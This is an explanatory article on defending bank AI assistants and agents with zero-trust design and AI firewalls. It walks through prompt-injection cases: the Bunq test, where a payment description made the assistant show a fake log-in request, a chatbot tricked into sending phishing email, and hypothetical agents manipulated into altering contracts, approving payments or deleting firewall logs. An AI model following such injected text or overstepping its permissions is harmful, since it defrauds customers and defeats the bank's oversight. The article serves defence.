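# Zero-trust network design and AI firewalls for generative AI in banks

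## What does a bank's AI assistant do, and how can text be used to attack it?

Zero-trust architecture and AI firewalls are two defences for the generative AI that banks run in their apps and back offices. In a zero-trust architecture, software checks every request before granting access, wherever on the network the request comes from. An AI firewall inspects the text going into and out of an AI service and allows, changes or blocks it. Both defences address an unusual weakness in how these services work. Each service uses a large language model (LLM), which produces text from the text it receives, so anyone who can get text to the model has some chance of steering it. An attacker may not need a stolen password or malicious software.

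### From the app to the model and back

Suppose a customer opens her bank's app and types "show me my recent transactions". The app sends the question to an application on the bank's servers, which identifies her account from her log-in and fetches the matching records. Engineers use the term retrieval for fetching records or documents and giving them to the model to read. The application then assembles the context, which is all the text the model reads before answering: the bank's standing instructions, the customer's question, usually the earlier part of the conversation, and the records. The model produces an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and the app displays it.

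The term "AI service" covers the model, its instructions, the data, any tools and the application around them. The difference between the service and the model matters for security because the model cannot access a customer's account on its own. Software controlled by the bank fetches every record the model reads and carries out every operation it requests, so the bank can add checks at several points.

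The bank's systems generate the date and amount in a transaction record, but the person who sent the money typed the description. An odd description that is harmless on a paper statement could mislead a model, which receives it alongside the bank's own instructions.

Finn, the assistant of the Dutch online bank Bunq, regularly handles questions of this kind. Bunq (2025) reported that customers most often asked how much they had spent on groceries that month, which Finn could hardly answer without reading their transactions. By the bank's own figures, Finn handles around 97% of user support activity and passes questions that need deeper knowledge to human specialists.

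### Assistants, staff tools and agents

A customer assistant like Finn serves one account holder at a time, and if the bank has built the retrieval step properly, only that person's records enter the context. A staff tool might help employees summarise a customer's file, search internal policies or draft a reply to a complaint. Its users are easier to vet, but it may have access to thousands of customers' records, many of which contain text that outsiders wrote.

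An agent is an AI service that can take actions. The model issues a tool call, which is a request for other software to carry out an operation such as freezing a card or preparing a payment. The result then goes back into the context for the next step. In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, six cyber-security agencies from five countries describe an agent as an LLM with external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows. They advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

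Banks are moving faster than that advice suggests. In December 2026 the Canadian bank BMO was promoting agents that service customers' cards, according to PYMNTS's *BMO Touts Agentic Card Servicing as Income Climbs 10%* (2026). The headline figure in PYMNTS's *51% of Banks Piloting AI Agents to Boost Productivity* (2026) suggests that pilots are common, though the figure depends heavily on which banks were surveyed. Services can also move from one category to another. Finn began as a conversational alternative to the app's search function and has since become what the trade site CX Today calls a multi-agent financial assistant.

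Customers also use agents from other companies, which banks trust less than their own. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reported in October that big US banks let outside agents see accounts but not move money on their own. That rule doesn't apply to a bank's own agent, which works inside the bank's systems with whatever privileges the bank has granted it.

### Why the model has no firm boundary between instructions and data

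Security engineers have dealt with a similar problem in SQL injection, where an attacker types part of a database command into a web form and a badly written website passes it to the database, which runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The developer writes the command in advance, and the website sends the visitor's text separately as a value, which the database never interprets as a command.

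In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that LLMs have no equivalent of the parameterised queries that eliminated SQL injection. A database can handle commands and values separately, but a model predicts the next token from all the text so far, whoever wrote it. David C therefore thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever eliminate prompt injection in the same way.

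Developers try to mark the difference by labeling each part of the context as coming from the operator, the user or a tool, and model makers train their models to give some labels more authority than others. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) treats such labels as good engineering practice but not as a hard security boundary.

*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) provides some direct evidence about why the labels fail. The researchers wrapped ordinary passages of web text in each of five labels in turn, then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the label from the model's internal activity. Because the words stayed the same under every label, the probe could learn only the effect of the label. They then ran the probe on a short conversation about gardening that included passages of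 the model's own reasoning. On average, the probe gave those passages an 85% probability of being reasoning with the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when the entire conversation was labelled as the user's words, so the result depended on the style of the text and the label made almost no difference.

Attacks also succeeded more often when this confusion was greater. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent send private data to an outsider, the success rate rose from 2% where measured confusion was lowest to 70% where it was highest. Probing requires access to a model's internals, and the gardening case used gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from 2025, so the figures may not carry over to the larger commercial models that a bank might rent today. Still, the finding explains why better labelling has reduced the problem without ending it.

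David C suggests thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its legitimate privileges for someone who lacks them. Ordinary software with this flaw can be fixed, but David C thinks an LLM cannot, and that the designer of a service that gives an LLM tools should ask what an attacker could do with direct access to them.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

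Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. In a direct injection, the attacker types this text into the chat as a user. One aim is to extract the model's context, which is the text it has been given to work with. The US standards institute NIST (2025) notes that attackers can sometimes get a model to reveal database rows it was only supposed to summarise by asking for them. It also cites research in which a small fixed set of questions recovered more than 60% of operators' hidden instructions for certain models and datasets. The harm to a bank would depend on what data the service had retrieved. A customer gains nothing by extracting her own transactions, but she could obtain a stranger's if the service retrieves too broadly.

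Attackers can also use direct injection to misuse a service's tools. In *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, Heaton (2026) describes how Inti De Ceukelaire, a researcher at the security company Intigriti, tested customer-service chatbots and earned over $50,000 in rewards for reporting flaws. Some of the chatbots could email a transcript of the conversation to the customer. De Ceukelaire forged a sender's address and typed an instruction into the chat, which made a company's chatbot send an email from the company's real support address. The email amounted to phishing, which means impersonating someone trustworthy. Heaton's account is second-hand and does not concern banks, but many banks also have a support mailbox.

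A jailbreak is a user's attempt to make a model produce what its developer or operator has forbidden, which in a bank might be investment advice. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), which sketches defences for a financial company's support system, recommends training the model not to give unverified financial advice. A user could try to defeat that training with a jailbreak. The damage is mostly to the bank's legal position and reputation, or to a customer who acts on the answer. NIST discusses jailbreaks together with direct injection, while Ye and colleagues count a jailbreak as injection only when the user's text imitates a source with more authority. The attacker's aim distinguishes the two better than the wording does, because an injection is meant to take control of the service rather than to obtain forbidden output.

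In an indirect injection, the attacker doesn't use the chat but hides malicious text in something the model will later read, such as a web page, an email, an uploaded invoice or a payment description. The user is innocent and, as NIST points out, is often the one harmed. NIST sorts the possible harms into loss of availability, integrity and privacy. For a bank's customer, the assistant could stop using one of its functions, give a false summary or a link to a counterfeit log-in page, or pass account details to an outsider.

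An attack on an AI agent can also cause financial losses. In one hypothetical case from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to alter contracts and approve payments. Every action carries the trusted agent's identity, so no alert goes off and the audit log looks normal.

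### The Bunq case

The best-documented example from a real bank is a test of the assistant at Bunq, which has more than 20 million customers. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe how their security company, Blue41, carried it out. The tester only had to send €0.02 to a target account with an indirect injection in the description field. When the account holder later asked the assistant a routine question about recent transactions, the service retrieved the records, including the tester's transfer, and placed them in the context. The model followed the text in the description and showed the customer a request to log in again that appeared to come from the bank.

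Such a message is a strong lure. Fraud by people posing as bank staff often starts with a text message asking the customer to complete an identification step, according to the Dutch financial regulator, the AFM, in a penalty decision against Bunq unrelated to the assistant. Customers have had years to learn to distrust text messages, but Blue41's version appeared inside the bank's own app, in the assistant's voice, and could mention the customer's real transactions. Bunq's *Irish users trust bank-built AI nearly twice as much as generic chatbots* (2026) adds a little to the concern, because a phisher could exploit that trust.

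Bunq had guardrails, which are filters meant to stop such attacks. According to Vissers and Van hamme, the guardrails detected a crude injection with high confidence, but a carefully written one was hard to tell from ordinary transaction data when a filter examined it in isolation. It became dangerous only in combination with the customer's question and the rest of the context. The test shows that the attack could work against a live bank's defences, but Vissers and Van hamme do not report the success rate, the number of attempts or the name of the filter.

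It was a controlled demonstration, with no report of theft or a real victim. The assistant moved no money, and a customer would still have had to fall for the request. Blue41 and Bunq discussed keeping unneeded description fields out of the assistant's context, separating data from instructions more clearly, restricting links in its answers and monitoring its behaviour. Vissers and Van hamme say both companies then confirmed that the changes had resolved the flaw, but they don't say which changes Bunq made.

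Almost everything known about the case comes from Blue41, which sells monitoring for AI agents and so has an interest in the conclusion that filters are not enough. Bunq appears to have made no public statement, and no independent reporting has surfaced. Another version of Blue41's post refers only to "a leading European bank". Still, the account is easy to believe, because NIST had described the same kind of attack a year earlier and a related flaw was found at another bank. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) reports that flaw without naming the bank, which fixed it two days after the report. The demonstration through payment references at that bank needed some help from the tester's own question.

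Evidence of criminals doing this is thinner. The OECD's incident-database entry *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) mentions two active campaigns in which hidden text on websites led people's AI agents to make unauthorised payments, but its summary was written by a machine. The security foundation OWASP ranked prompt injection first in its 2026 list of risks to LLM applications, for the third time running. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reported that it would have missed the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP's explanation is that companies fight injection hard, so fewer clean cases reach public databases. That may be right, but the count would look much the same if most criminals had not yet tried it. In that case, the low count should not reassure a bank that is about to give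 its assistant more tools.

### Access and meaning

In the Bunq test, the customer was allowed to see her transactions, the assistant was allowed to fetch them for her, and a stranger was allowed to send her two cents. An access check would have found nothing wrong with the request, though a stricter rule could have kept the description field out of the assistant's context. Zero-trust architecture addresses the question of who may access what, which a computer can answer with fixed rules about identities, records and tools.

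AI firewalls assess what a piece of text would make the model do. This depends on the text's meaning, which no fixed rule can settle, because the same sentence can be harmless in a bank statement and harmful in the model's context. A filter therefore has to estimate, and Bunq's guardrails estimated wrongly. When a filter is wrong, the attacker can get only as much out of the service as its access allows, which is much less for an assistant that can only read and reply than for an agent that can make payments.

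## What does zero-trust architecture ask of an AI service?

Most organisations used to defend their computers at the edge of the network. A firewall blocked outsiders, and employees who had logged in on the inside could reach many systems. An attacker who got inside could also move from one machine to the next with little to stop them, which security engineers call lateral movement. Remote work and cloud computing weakened this defence further, because much of what companies wanted to protect was now outside the network edge.

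In 2004 the Jericho Forum, an association of corporate security officers, publicised the case against trusting a computer based on its network location. John Kindervag later coined the term "zero trust" at the research firm Forrester. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published as NIST Special Publication 800-207, turned the idea into a reference model. It describes zero trust as a set of concepts meant to "minimize uncertainty in enforcing accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that the defender treats as already compromised. Least privilege means giving each person or program only the access its task needs.

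The publication addresses US federal agencies and is voluntary for banks. So is NIST's *Implementing a Zero Trust Architecture*, a later guide to example systems that the institute worked on with 24 collaborators. The 2020 publication does not discuss language models, so applying it to an AI service takes some interpretation.

### How software decides on a request

In the model, a subject (a person using an application and device, or a program acting alone) requests access to a resource such as a database. A policy decision point grants or denies the request, and a policy enforcement point in the path between subject and resource enforces the decision. Rose and colleagues divide the decision point into a policy engine, which makes the decision, and a policy administrator, which puts it into effect.

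Suppose a bank employee asks a staff tool to summarise a customer's file. The tool's request reaches an enforcement point in front of the document store, the database that holds the service's records. The enforcement point sends the request to the policy administrator, which forwards it to the policy engine. The engine approves or refuses the request and logs its decision. If it approves, the administrator issues a credential for that session and tells the enforcement point to open the connection. If it refuses, or later withdraws its approval, the administrator tells the enforcement point to shut the connection. These messages travel on a separate control channel that the staff tool and the document store cannot reach directly, so taking over the tool is not enough to rewrite the decision.

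The engine decides using a trust algorithm. Its inputs are the request, the subject's identity and privileges, the state of the device or software in use, the resource's own requirements (a second log-in factor, for example), and intelligence about current threats. In one version, the engine grants access only if the request meets every criterion on a list. In another, it computes a weighted score, and a middling score might allow the subject to read a file but not change it.

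The engine can also evaluate each request alone or compare it with the subject's recent history. Rose and colleagues describe a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day. If the count passes 100, an algorithm that keeps a history can raise an alert, while one that evaluates each request separately may miss the change. A bank would benefit from the history, because an attacker who has manipulated a staff tool would probably make it fetch records it is allowed to access, but in unusually large numbers.

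An agent's normal behaviour is harder to define than a clerk's. Identity specialists Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo note in NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* that agents can try several unpredictable paths to the same goal, much faster and at a much larger scale than a person could. A bank that raised its alert thresholds to allow for this would also miss more attacks.

These decisions take effect only at the enforcement point. The area beyond it is the implicit trust zone, which Rose and colleagues compare to the boarding area of an airport, where everyone has passed the same checkpoint and counts as trusted. They want each zone to be as small as possible, with enforcement points close to the resources. An AI service that checked only the customer's log-in would have a very large zone, where the application, document store, model and tools would all accept anything that came from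 inside it.

A bank can shrink that zone by putting separate enforcement points in front of the document store and each tool. But no enforcement point can separate a stranger's payment description from the bank's own instructions inside the model's context, because both have already passed the last one.

### The seven tenets, applied

Rose and colleagues set out seven tenets, which they describe as an ideal that an organisation may not fully reach. The table lists each tenet in shortened form, with one reading of what it would require for four parts of an AI service. The model endpoint is the network address that the application sends the context to and receives the model's reply from.

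| Tenet | Model endpoint | Document store | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Every data source and computing service is a resource | Protect it like any other service, even if a supplier hosts it | Include the copies and search indexes made for retrieval | List each tool separately, including third-party ones | List it too, since other programs can call it |
| 2. Secure all communication, wherever it comes from | Encrypt traffic and identify callers, even on the bank's own network | Hold the bank's retrieval software to the same standard as an outside caller | Accept calls only from callers that prove their identity | Have it prove its identity and check what it connects to |
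| 3. Grant access per session, with least privilege | Access to the model brings no access to data | Release only the records this user needs for this task | Permission to read a balance does not include permission to pay | End its access when the task ends |
| 4. Decide by dynamic policy | Refuse unapproved applications or odd volumes of traffic | Weigh the sensitivity of the record and the role of the user | Set stricter conditions for a payment than for a look-up | Weigh its identity, the user it serves and its recent behaviour |
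| 5. Monitor the integrity and security of every asset | Check the model version and the software hosting it | Watch for known flaws and unexpected changes | Check versions and cut off tools with known flaws | Check that it runs the approved code and instructions |
| 6. Authenticate and authorise strictly before access, and keep re-evaluating | Cut off an application that shows signs of compromise | Check again when a request goes to a new collection | Check again for each new kind of operation | Re-authenticate it during long tasks |
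| 7. Collect information and use it to improve security | Log which application called, and when | Log which records went to whom | Log refusals as well as completed calls | Tie each action to the agent and the person behind it |

A well-run bank probably does much of this for its databases already. Agents are harder to handle, partly because they can become unsafe during a session. The definition of zero trust refers to per-request decisions, but the third tenet grants access per session, and Rose and colleagues accept that trust may have been evaluated only "sometime recently". An office worker rarely turns hostile mid-session, but an agent can in effect do so if a hostile document enters its context between tool calls. A permission that was sensible at the start of the session may then be dangerous a second later.

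The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies describe how this could go wrong in a hypothetical support system, where an agent sorts customers' tickets and looks up their accounts. The organisation adds a third-party scheduling component without properly reviewing its privileges, and the agent reuses authorisation decisions made at start-up. An attacker who compromises the component can then call account-management functions that should have required a fresh check, and goes on to reach neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

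The fifth tenet has a different weakness. On an ordinary server, an integrity check can reveal that someone has replaced a program or failed to install a security update. Prompt injection can work without changing the model's files or the agent's code, so the check would find both intact while the agent followed an attacker's instructions.

Applying the tenets also creates problems. Logs of an AI service may contain customers' questions and account details, and Rose and colleagues warn that stored monitoring data becomes a target and should have the most restrictive access rules. No connection between resources opens without the policy engine and policy administrator, so a failure in either can stop an entire organisation from working. Rose and colleagues also expect badly configured rules to refuse legitimate requests during an early tuning phase. Such failures and refusals would affect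 an agent that makes dozens of tool calls to answer one question more than a person who opens one file.

### Customers, the public and other people's agents

The tenets cover work inside an organisation or with its partners. Rose and colleagues exclude anonymous public and consumer-facing processes because an organisation cannot impose its internal policies on outsiders. For example, a bank can require employees to use managed laptops with current software, but it cannot set such rules for customers' phones.

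A bank can set password rules for registered customers, offer or require a second log-in factor, and watch incoming requests for signs of automation, such as a sudden rise in traffic from browsers its customers do not normally use. The zero-trust tenets do not directly apply to a chatbot on a public web page with no log-in.

This exclusion covers only the connection between the customer and the bank. The application, document store, model and tools behind that connection belong to the bank or its suppliers, so the bank can apply all seven tenets among them. It can then check these components strictly, even though its check on the person and the phone is fairly weak.

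A customer's own AI agent is harder to identify. Fisher and Galluzzo write in NIST's August post that businesses have little or no control over such an agent's identity, and may struggle to tell it from the customer if she has given it her password. The standards body FIDO is looking at credentials that tie an agent to its user, but that work is at an early stage. The big US banks' rule that outside agents may not move money on their own is blunt but understandable while banks cannot reliably recognise those agents.

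### What six cyber-security agencies recommend for agents

The US agency CISA (2026) announced joint guidance from six agencies on 1 May. The agencies tell organisations to manage AI agents within their existing security frameworks, and they include NIST's zero-trust publication among the frameworks to follow. Much of their technical advice concerns identity.

Developers should build each agent as a distinct principal, with its own identity and unique cryptographic keys or certificates. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners point out that attackers can steal keys when organisations leave them unchanged for long periods, share them among agents or protect them poorly. If each agent has its own key, the bank can tell which key a thief used and cancel it without stopping the other agents.

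Agents should use mutual transport layer security to authenticate every call to each other and to other services. Both sides present certificates to prove their identity, whereas on the ordinary web usually only the site does. The organisation should also keep a trusted registry of agents and their approved roles, compare it periodically with the agents actually running, and deny access to any agent or key that is not in the registry.

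The agencies are stricter about timing than the 2020 tenets. They recommend that a central policy decision point verify identity and authorisation for each request, and that agents supply a fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call. Credentials should expire when the job is complete. These measures would have prevented the support agent in their scenario from relying on a decision made at start-up.

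All of this would make it much harder for an outsider to pose as one of the bank's agents. It would offer little protection when a genuine agent reads hostile text, because the agent's key, certificate and registry entry would all still be valid. Besides identity checks, the agencies recommend injection filters, isolation and human approval for high-impact actions. Their scenarios are hypothetical, and they give no data on how much any of these measures reduces successful attacks.

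That uncertainty helps to explain the agencies' advice to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, the advice would rule out any agent that reads customers' transactions, because financial records are sensitive by almost any definition. A bank that uses such agents anyway can still follow some of the agencies' other advice. They suggest classifying an agent's actions by likely impact, likelihood and reversibility, which would rank a balance look-up as much less risky than an irreversible payment. They also want the system's designers or operators, never the agent itself, to decide which actions need a person's approval.

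### NIST's unfinished work on agent identity

NIST is trying to work out how its older rules on identity apply to agents. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) proposed a project in February to demonstrate this with commercially available technology, drawing on the zero-trust publication among others. Much of their paper consists of questions, including how to establish least privilege for an agent whose actions nobody can fully predict, how an agent should prove that it is acting on a person's behalf, and how to reduce the impact of a prompt injection after it occurs.

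Those are the right questions for a bank, but the first phase would cover only some of the AI systems banks run. Booth and colleagues leave out services that only answer from retrieved documents, as well as external agents from untrusted sources. The first phase would cover a staff agent that works across several internal systems, but not a customer assistant that looks up transactions and replies, even though the Bunq test showed that such an assistant is open to attack.

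In a November conference talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo (2026) put the number of formal responses at more than 600. A related NIST request for information on securing agents drew similar views. According to Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), respondents agreed that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents. Okta, Twilio, Cloudflare and others wanted agents to have unique credentials that an organisation could revoke at machine speed. Some of these companies sell identity services, so they have a commercial interest in agents having their own identities.

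In the August post, Fisher and Galluzzo object to people lending agents their own passwords, which makes it impossible to tell later who did what. They also object to long-lived access keys and bearer tokens, which work for anyone who gets hold of them. They advise giving each agent its own identifier, bound to the person or system operating it, and short-lived tokens valid only for a particular service and a narrow purpose. In September, NIST (2026) finalised its guidelines on protecting such tokens.

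Fisher and Galluzzo are also wary of relying on human approval. If an agent asks too often, its user may start to click "allow" without reading, a habit they call consent fatigue. A bank that required staff to approve every step might then have a record of approvals given without thought.

Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026) continued the series in October. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the project's web page, lists its status as "soliciting comments", and the planned practice guide does not yet exist. For now, a bank has to assemble its own rules for agents from general standards.

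### The confused deputy

The agencies describe their procurement case as an example of a confused deputy. The organisation evaluated the agent's permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents gradually came to rely on its output and trust its actions. The attacker, who had compromised a minor tool, then sent the agent carefully worded requests, and it did things for the attacker that an ordinary user could not have done.

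Zero trust would have removed some of the conditions that allowed this. Regular reviews might have exposed the excess privileges, and an enforcement point in front of the contract archive could have refused changes the current task did not require. The trust between agents is harder to address. A certificate would have shown the other agents that a message came from the procurement agent, but not that its contents were sound. Approving payments was also part of the agent's job, so a request to pay a normal amount to a plausible supplier might still have gone through.

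The remedy is clearer in another of the agencies' examples, in which an organisation gives a software-update agent broad permission to change files on company devices. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to install a security patch and clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow it to delete the logs. An access check that considers only the agent's permissions will approve the request. A better check would allow only actions that both the agent and the insider are permitted to take. Booth and colleagues list linking user identities to agents as one of the areas their project could explore.

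That remedy works only when the person giving the order has fewer rights than the agent. In the Bunq test, the account holder gave the order, so the rights she shared with the assistant still included access to the record with the harmful description. The tester never asked the assistant for access to anything, so there was no second set of permissions to check.

Rose and colleagues anticipated part of the problem in 2020. They were writing about AI and other software that manages network security, not customer assistants, and they warned that an attacker able to interact with such an agent might trick it into performing a task on the attacker's behalf. They noted that an agent might need only a simple access key for work that would require a second log-in factor from a person, and they described how agents should authenticate themselves as an open issue. Stronger authentication would help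 against someone impersonating the agent, but not against someone tricking the real agent.

### When a valid request carries a harmful instruction

The same two-cent transfer would pass every check at a bank that had implemented every tenet. The payment system accepts the transfer from a properly identified payer. The account holder later logs in with a second factor and asks about her transactions. The application proves its identity to the document store, where an enforcement point confirms that it is requesting only her records. The model endpoint also verifies the application. Encrypted connections protect the transfer's description from tampering, so the model receives it exactly as the attacker typed it.

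Indirect injection can work even when every access check is correct. The trust algorithm has information about the subject, the software, the resource and current threats, but it does not assess what the text in a record would make a model do. Rose and colleagues acknowledge a similar limit for stolen passwords, since an attacker with valid credentials may still access whatever the account can. Indirect injection is easier in one respect, because the attacker doesn't need the credentials.

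Booth and colleagues suggest tracking where prompts and data come from, so that the system's policy can take their origin into account when an agent asks to act. A bank could, for example, refuse any payment request from an agent whose context contains text written by outsiders, without having to judge what the text means. Applied strictly, however, this rule would block a lot of useful work, because nearly all invoices, emails and payment descriptions come from outsiders.

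Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, distinguish between access control, which governs the data a system may read, and "action control", which governs, at the moment of action, what it may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do. They would move enforcement to the tool call. This fits the Bunq case, where reading the record was legitimate and the problem was what the model did next.

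Defenders of zero trust can answer that it was never meant to recognise every attack. Rose and colleagues assume that an attacker is already present, and aim to prevent data breaches and limit lateral movement. Limits on an agent's permissions work similarly, because they still restrict what it can do after an injection has succeeded. A cleverly worded payment description may fool a model, and perhaps a filter too, but it cannot influence an enforcement point that never reads it. For example, a rule that lets an agent pay only recipients the customer has already approved applies whatever the model has read.

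Least privilege helps less when the harm comes from the assistant's words. Bunq's assistant needed only the privilege of showing text to the customer to cause harm. Least privilege could have helped only by keeping the payment description field out of the assistant's context, which would have made the assistant less useful because customers use those descriptions to recognise their payments.

For agents that can act, protection depends on how narrow the permissions are and where the checks are placed. A permission to "make payments" lets an attacker do far more than a permission to pay one approved supplier up to a fixed amount. The enforcement point also has to be on the only route to the payment system, because an agent with a second, unguarded route can avoid the check.

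## How is the network around a bank's model laid out?

Whether an attacker can get around an enforcement point depends largely on how the bank lays out its network. *A Zero Trust Architecture Model for Access Control in Cloud-Native Applications* (Chandramouli and Butcher, 2023), published as NIST Special Publication 800-207A, describes a layout for applications made up of many small services spread across data centres and clouds. The paper doesn't discuss language models, but an AI service is usually an application of this kind, and the design below adapts the paper's components to a bank's customer assistant. Butcher works for Tetrate, which sells software for such networks.

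### Eight segments

A segment is a part of a network with a controlled border. CISA's *Microsegmentation in Zero Trust* (2025) describes micro-segmentation as making segments small enough that each server can communicate only with the servers it needs, instead of sharing one large segment with the whole data centre.

The assistant's network has eight segments:

- The public edge receives traffic from customers' phones.
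- The application runs the conversation and assembles the context.
- The model gateway is the only entrance to the models, which makes it a natural place for an AI firewall.
- The model servers run the model.
- The document store holds the records copied for retrieval.
- The tools are small programs that carry out the model's tool calls.
- The core banking systems hold the accounts and move the money.
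- The logs record what happened everywhere else.

The table lists every connection the bank opens. The token it mentions is a small signed file that names the customer and soon expires.

| Connection | Proof of identity | What may pass | Refused by default, for example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's phone to public edge | Certificate from the edge; log-in and second factor from the customer | Chat messages | Requests without a log-in; direct connections to inner segments |
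| Public edge to application | Certificates from both; customer's token | Chat messages from logged-in customers | Administrative functions |
| Application to document store | Certificates from both; customer's token | Reading this customer's records | Reads without a token; bulk exports; changes |
| Application to model gateway | Certificates from both | A context and the reply to it | Unapproved models |
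| Model gateway to model servers | Certificates from both | A context and the reply to it | Calls that bypass the gateway |
| Application to tools | Certificates from both; customer's token | Listed operations, such as a balance look-up | Unlisted operations |
| Tools to core banking | Certificates from both; customer's token | The one operation each tool exists for | Other customers' accounts |
| Core banking to document store | Certificates from both | Scheduled copies of the fields the assistant needs | Requests in the other direction |
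| Every other segment to logs | Certificates from both | New entries | Reading, changing or deleting entries |

The model servers have no connection to the document store, the tools or core banking, so a model that an attacker has influenced can only return text or a tool call to the application. The application has more connections than any other segment except the logs, so it is the most useful segment for an attacker to take over.

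The bank can write these rules in two ways. Network rules specify addresses and ports, so someone has to update them whenever software moves to another machine. Identity rules specify services. In one example from Chandramouli and Butcher, one service may call another, but only to read from a single path. They recommend using both, with fairly static network rules underneath and more detailed identity rules on top. Identity rules alone would not satisfy some existing requirements, such as the payment card industry's security standard, PCI DSS.

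### How one program recognises another

A workload is a running piece of software, such as the balance tool. A workload identity gives it a short-lived certificate instead of a long-lived password.

SPIFFE is an open standard for workload identities. Each workload has a SPIFFE ID, a unique name written like a web address. The ID is stored in a signed document, usually an X.509 certificate, the type websites use. The bank's own certificate service issues these documents and replaces them before they expire.

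In Chandramouli and Butcher's design, a small proxy called a sidecar runs beside each service and intercepts all its traffic. When the application calls the balance tool, the two sidecars check each other's certificates through mutual transport layer security. The tool's sidecar then rejects the request unless a rule allows this caller to request this operation. These checks run outside the application's own code, so a programming mistake there cannot bypass them.

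In Chandramouli and Butcher's design, services authenticate each other when they open a connection and again when it expires, which may be after only 15 to 30 minutes. Authenticating every request would be ideal, but they consider it too disruptive to response times. The sidecar can still apply its rules to each request. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want a fresh proof of identity before every privileged call, and a bank could reserve that stricter rule for tools that move money.

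### Whose permissions retrieval should use

Software often logs in to a database with a service account, which belongs to a program rather than a person. The easiest way to build retrieval is to give the application one service account that can read every customer's records, and rely on the application to request the right ones. The document store then cannot detect a wrong request. A programming error, or a search that an attacker has influenced through the model, could put another customer's records into the model's context. The application would then be a confused deputy, and the store would log an ordinary read by an authorised account.

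Chandramouli and Butcher recommend sending the user's identity along with the service's. After the customer logs in, the system exchanges their external credential for an internal token, and each service that receives the token checks its signature. For every request, the system must also confirm that the user may act on the resource. They accept the application itself making this check, but describe enforcement in the sidecar as "particularly effective".

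For retrieval, a bank should also check access in the document store. The store can read the customer's identity from the token and search only that customer's records, whatever the application requests. A sidecar can block a request for the wrong collection, but it usually cannot filter individual rows in a database.

Staff tools are harder because many employees may have access to overlapping sets of files. The program that builds the search index has to read all of them, so the index needs to keep each file's access list beside its text. The store should apply the employee's permissions before it selects the best matches. If the application filters the results afterwards, one missing check can put a forbidden file into the context. Access lists in the index also go out of date, so an employee who changes departments may still be able to search her old department's files until the next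 update.

An agent that works overnight has no logged-in user whose permissions it could use. It needs its own identity and access to only a short list of records, or it will become another service account with broad access.

### A balance question

Suppose a customer asks the assistant for her balance.

1. Her phone sends the question to the public edge with her log-in credential. The edge checks the credential and obtains an internal token that names her.
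2. The edge passes the question and the token to the application.
3. The application keeps the token out of the context. It sends the standing instructions and the question through the model gateway to a model server.
4. The model returns a tool call for a balance look-up.
5. The application sends the call to the balance tool and attaches the token. The tool takes the customer's identity from the token and ignores any customer number in the model's text.
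6. The tool queries core banking, which confirms that the account is hers and returns the balance.
7. The application adds the balance to the context and calls the model again. The model's answer returns to her phone through the application and the edge.

The fifth step protects other customers. Hostile text might lead the model to request someone else's balance, but the token would still identify the customer who logged in, so core banking would release only that customer's figures.

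This one answer takes eight requests, not counting the log entries. The second call to the model can reuse the connections from the first, which saves the time of checking the certificates again.

### What a stolen service credential reaches

Suppose an attacker steals the credential the application uses to identify itself. In a flat network, where every machine can connect to every other, the attacker could use it from an infected laptop in a branch office. The table compares that case with two versions of the theft in the segmented network.

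| Target | Flat network, broad service account | Segmented network, stolen certificate and key | Segmented network, attacker controls the application |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document store | Every customer's records | Nothing without a customer's token | Records of customers who use the assistant during the attack |
| Tools | Every operation open to the account | Nothing without a customer's token | Listed operations for those customers |
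| Core banking | Direct connection | No route | Only through the tools |
| Model | Unlimited use | Use until the certificate expires, from an approved location | Use at will, including false answers to customers |
| Logs | Possibly reading and deleting | False new entries until the certificate expires | False new entries |

An attacker who has only the certificate and its key can do very little with them, because the network rules accept the application's connections only from its own segment. An attacker who controls the running application can do much more harm, because they receive new certificates as the old ones expire and see the token of every customer who starts a chat. Over several weeks, those customers could make up a large share of the bank's total. Segmentation would slow the theft and give the bank more time to notice it, but the application would still need careful protection.

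Amanna and Shinde (2025), in *Securing Generative AI in Healthcare*, describe the 2024 attack on Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical bills. The attackers used stolen credentials for a remote-access portal that reportedly had no second log-in factor. They moved through the network and launched ransomware that paralysed billing and payments across the US health system for weeks. Amanna and Shinde blame a lack of internal segmentation and least privilege. The attackers got in with a remote-access log-in rather than a service credential, but the segments are meant to prevent the kind of movement through the network that followed.

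### Outgoing traffic, keys and logs

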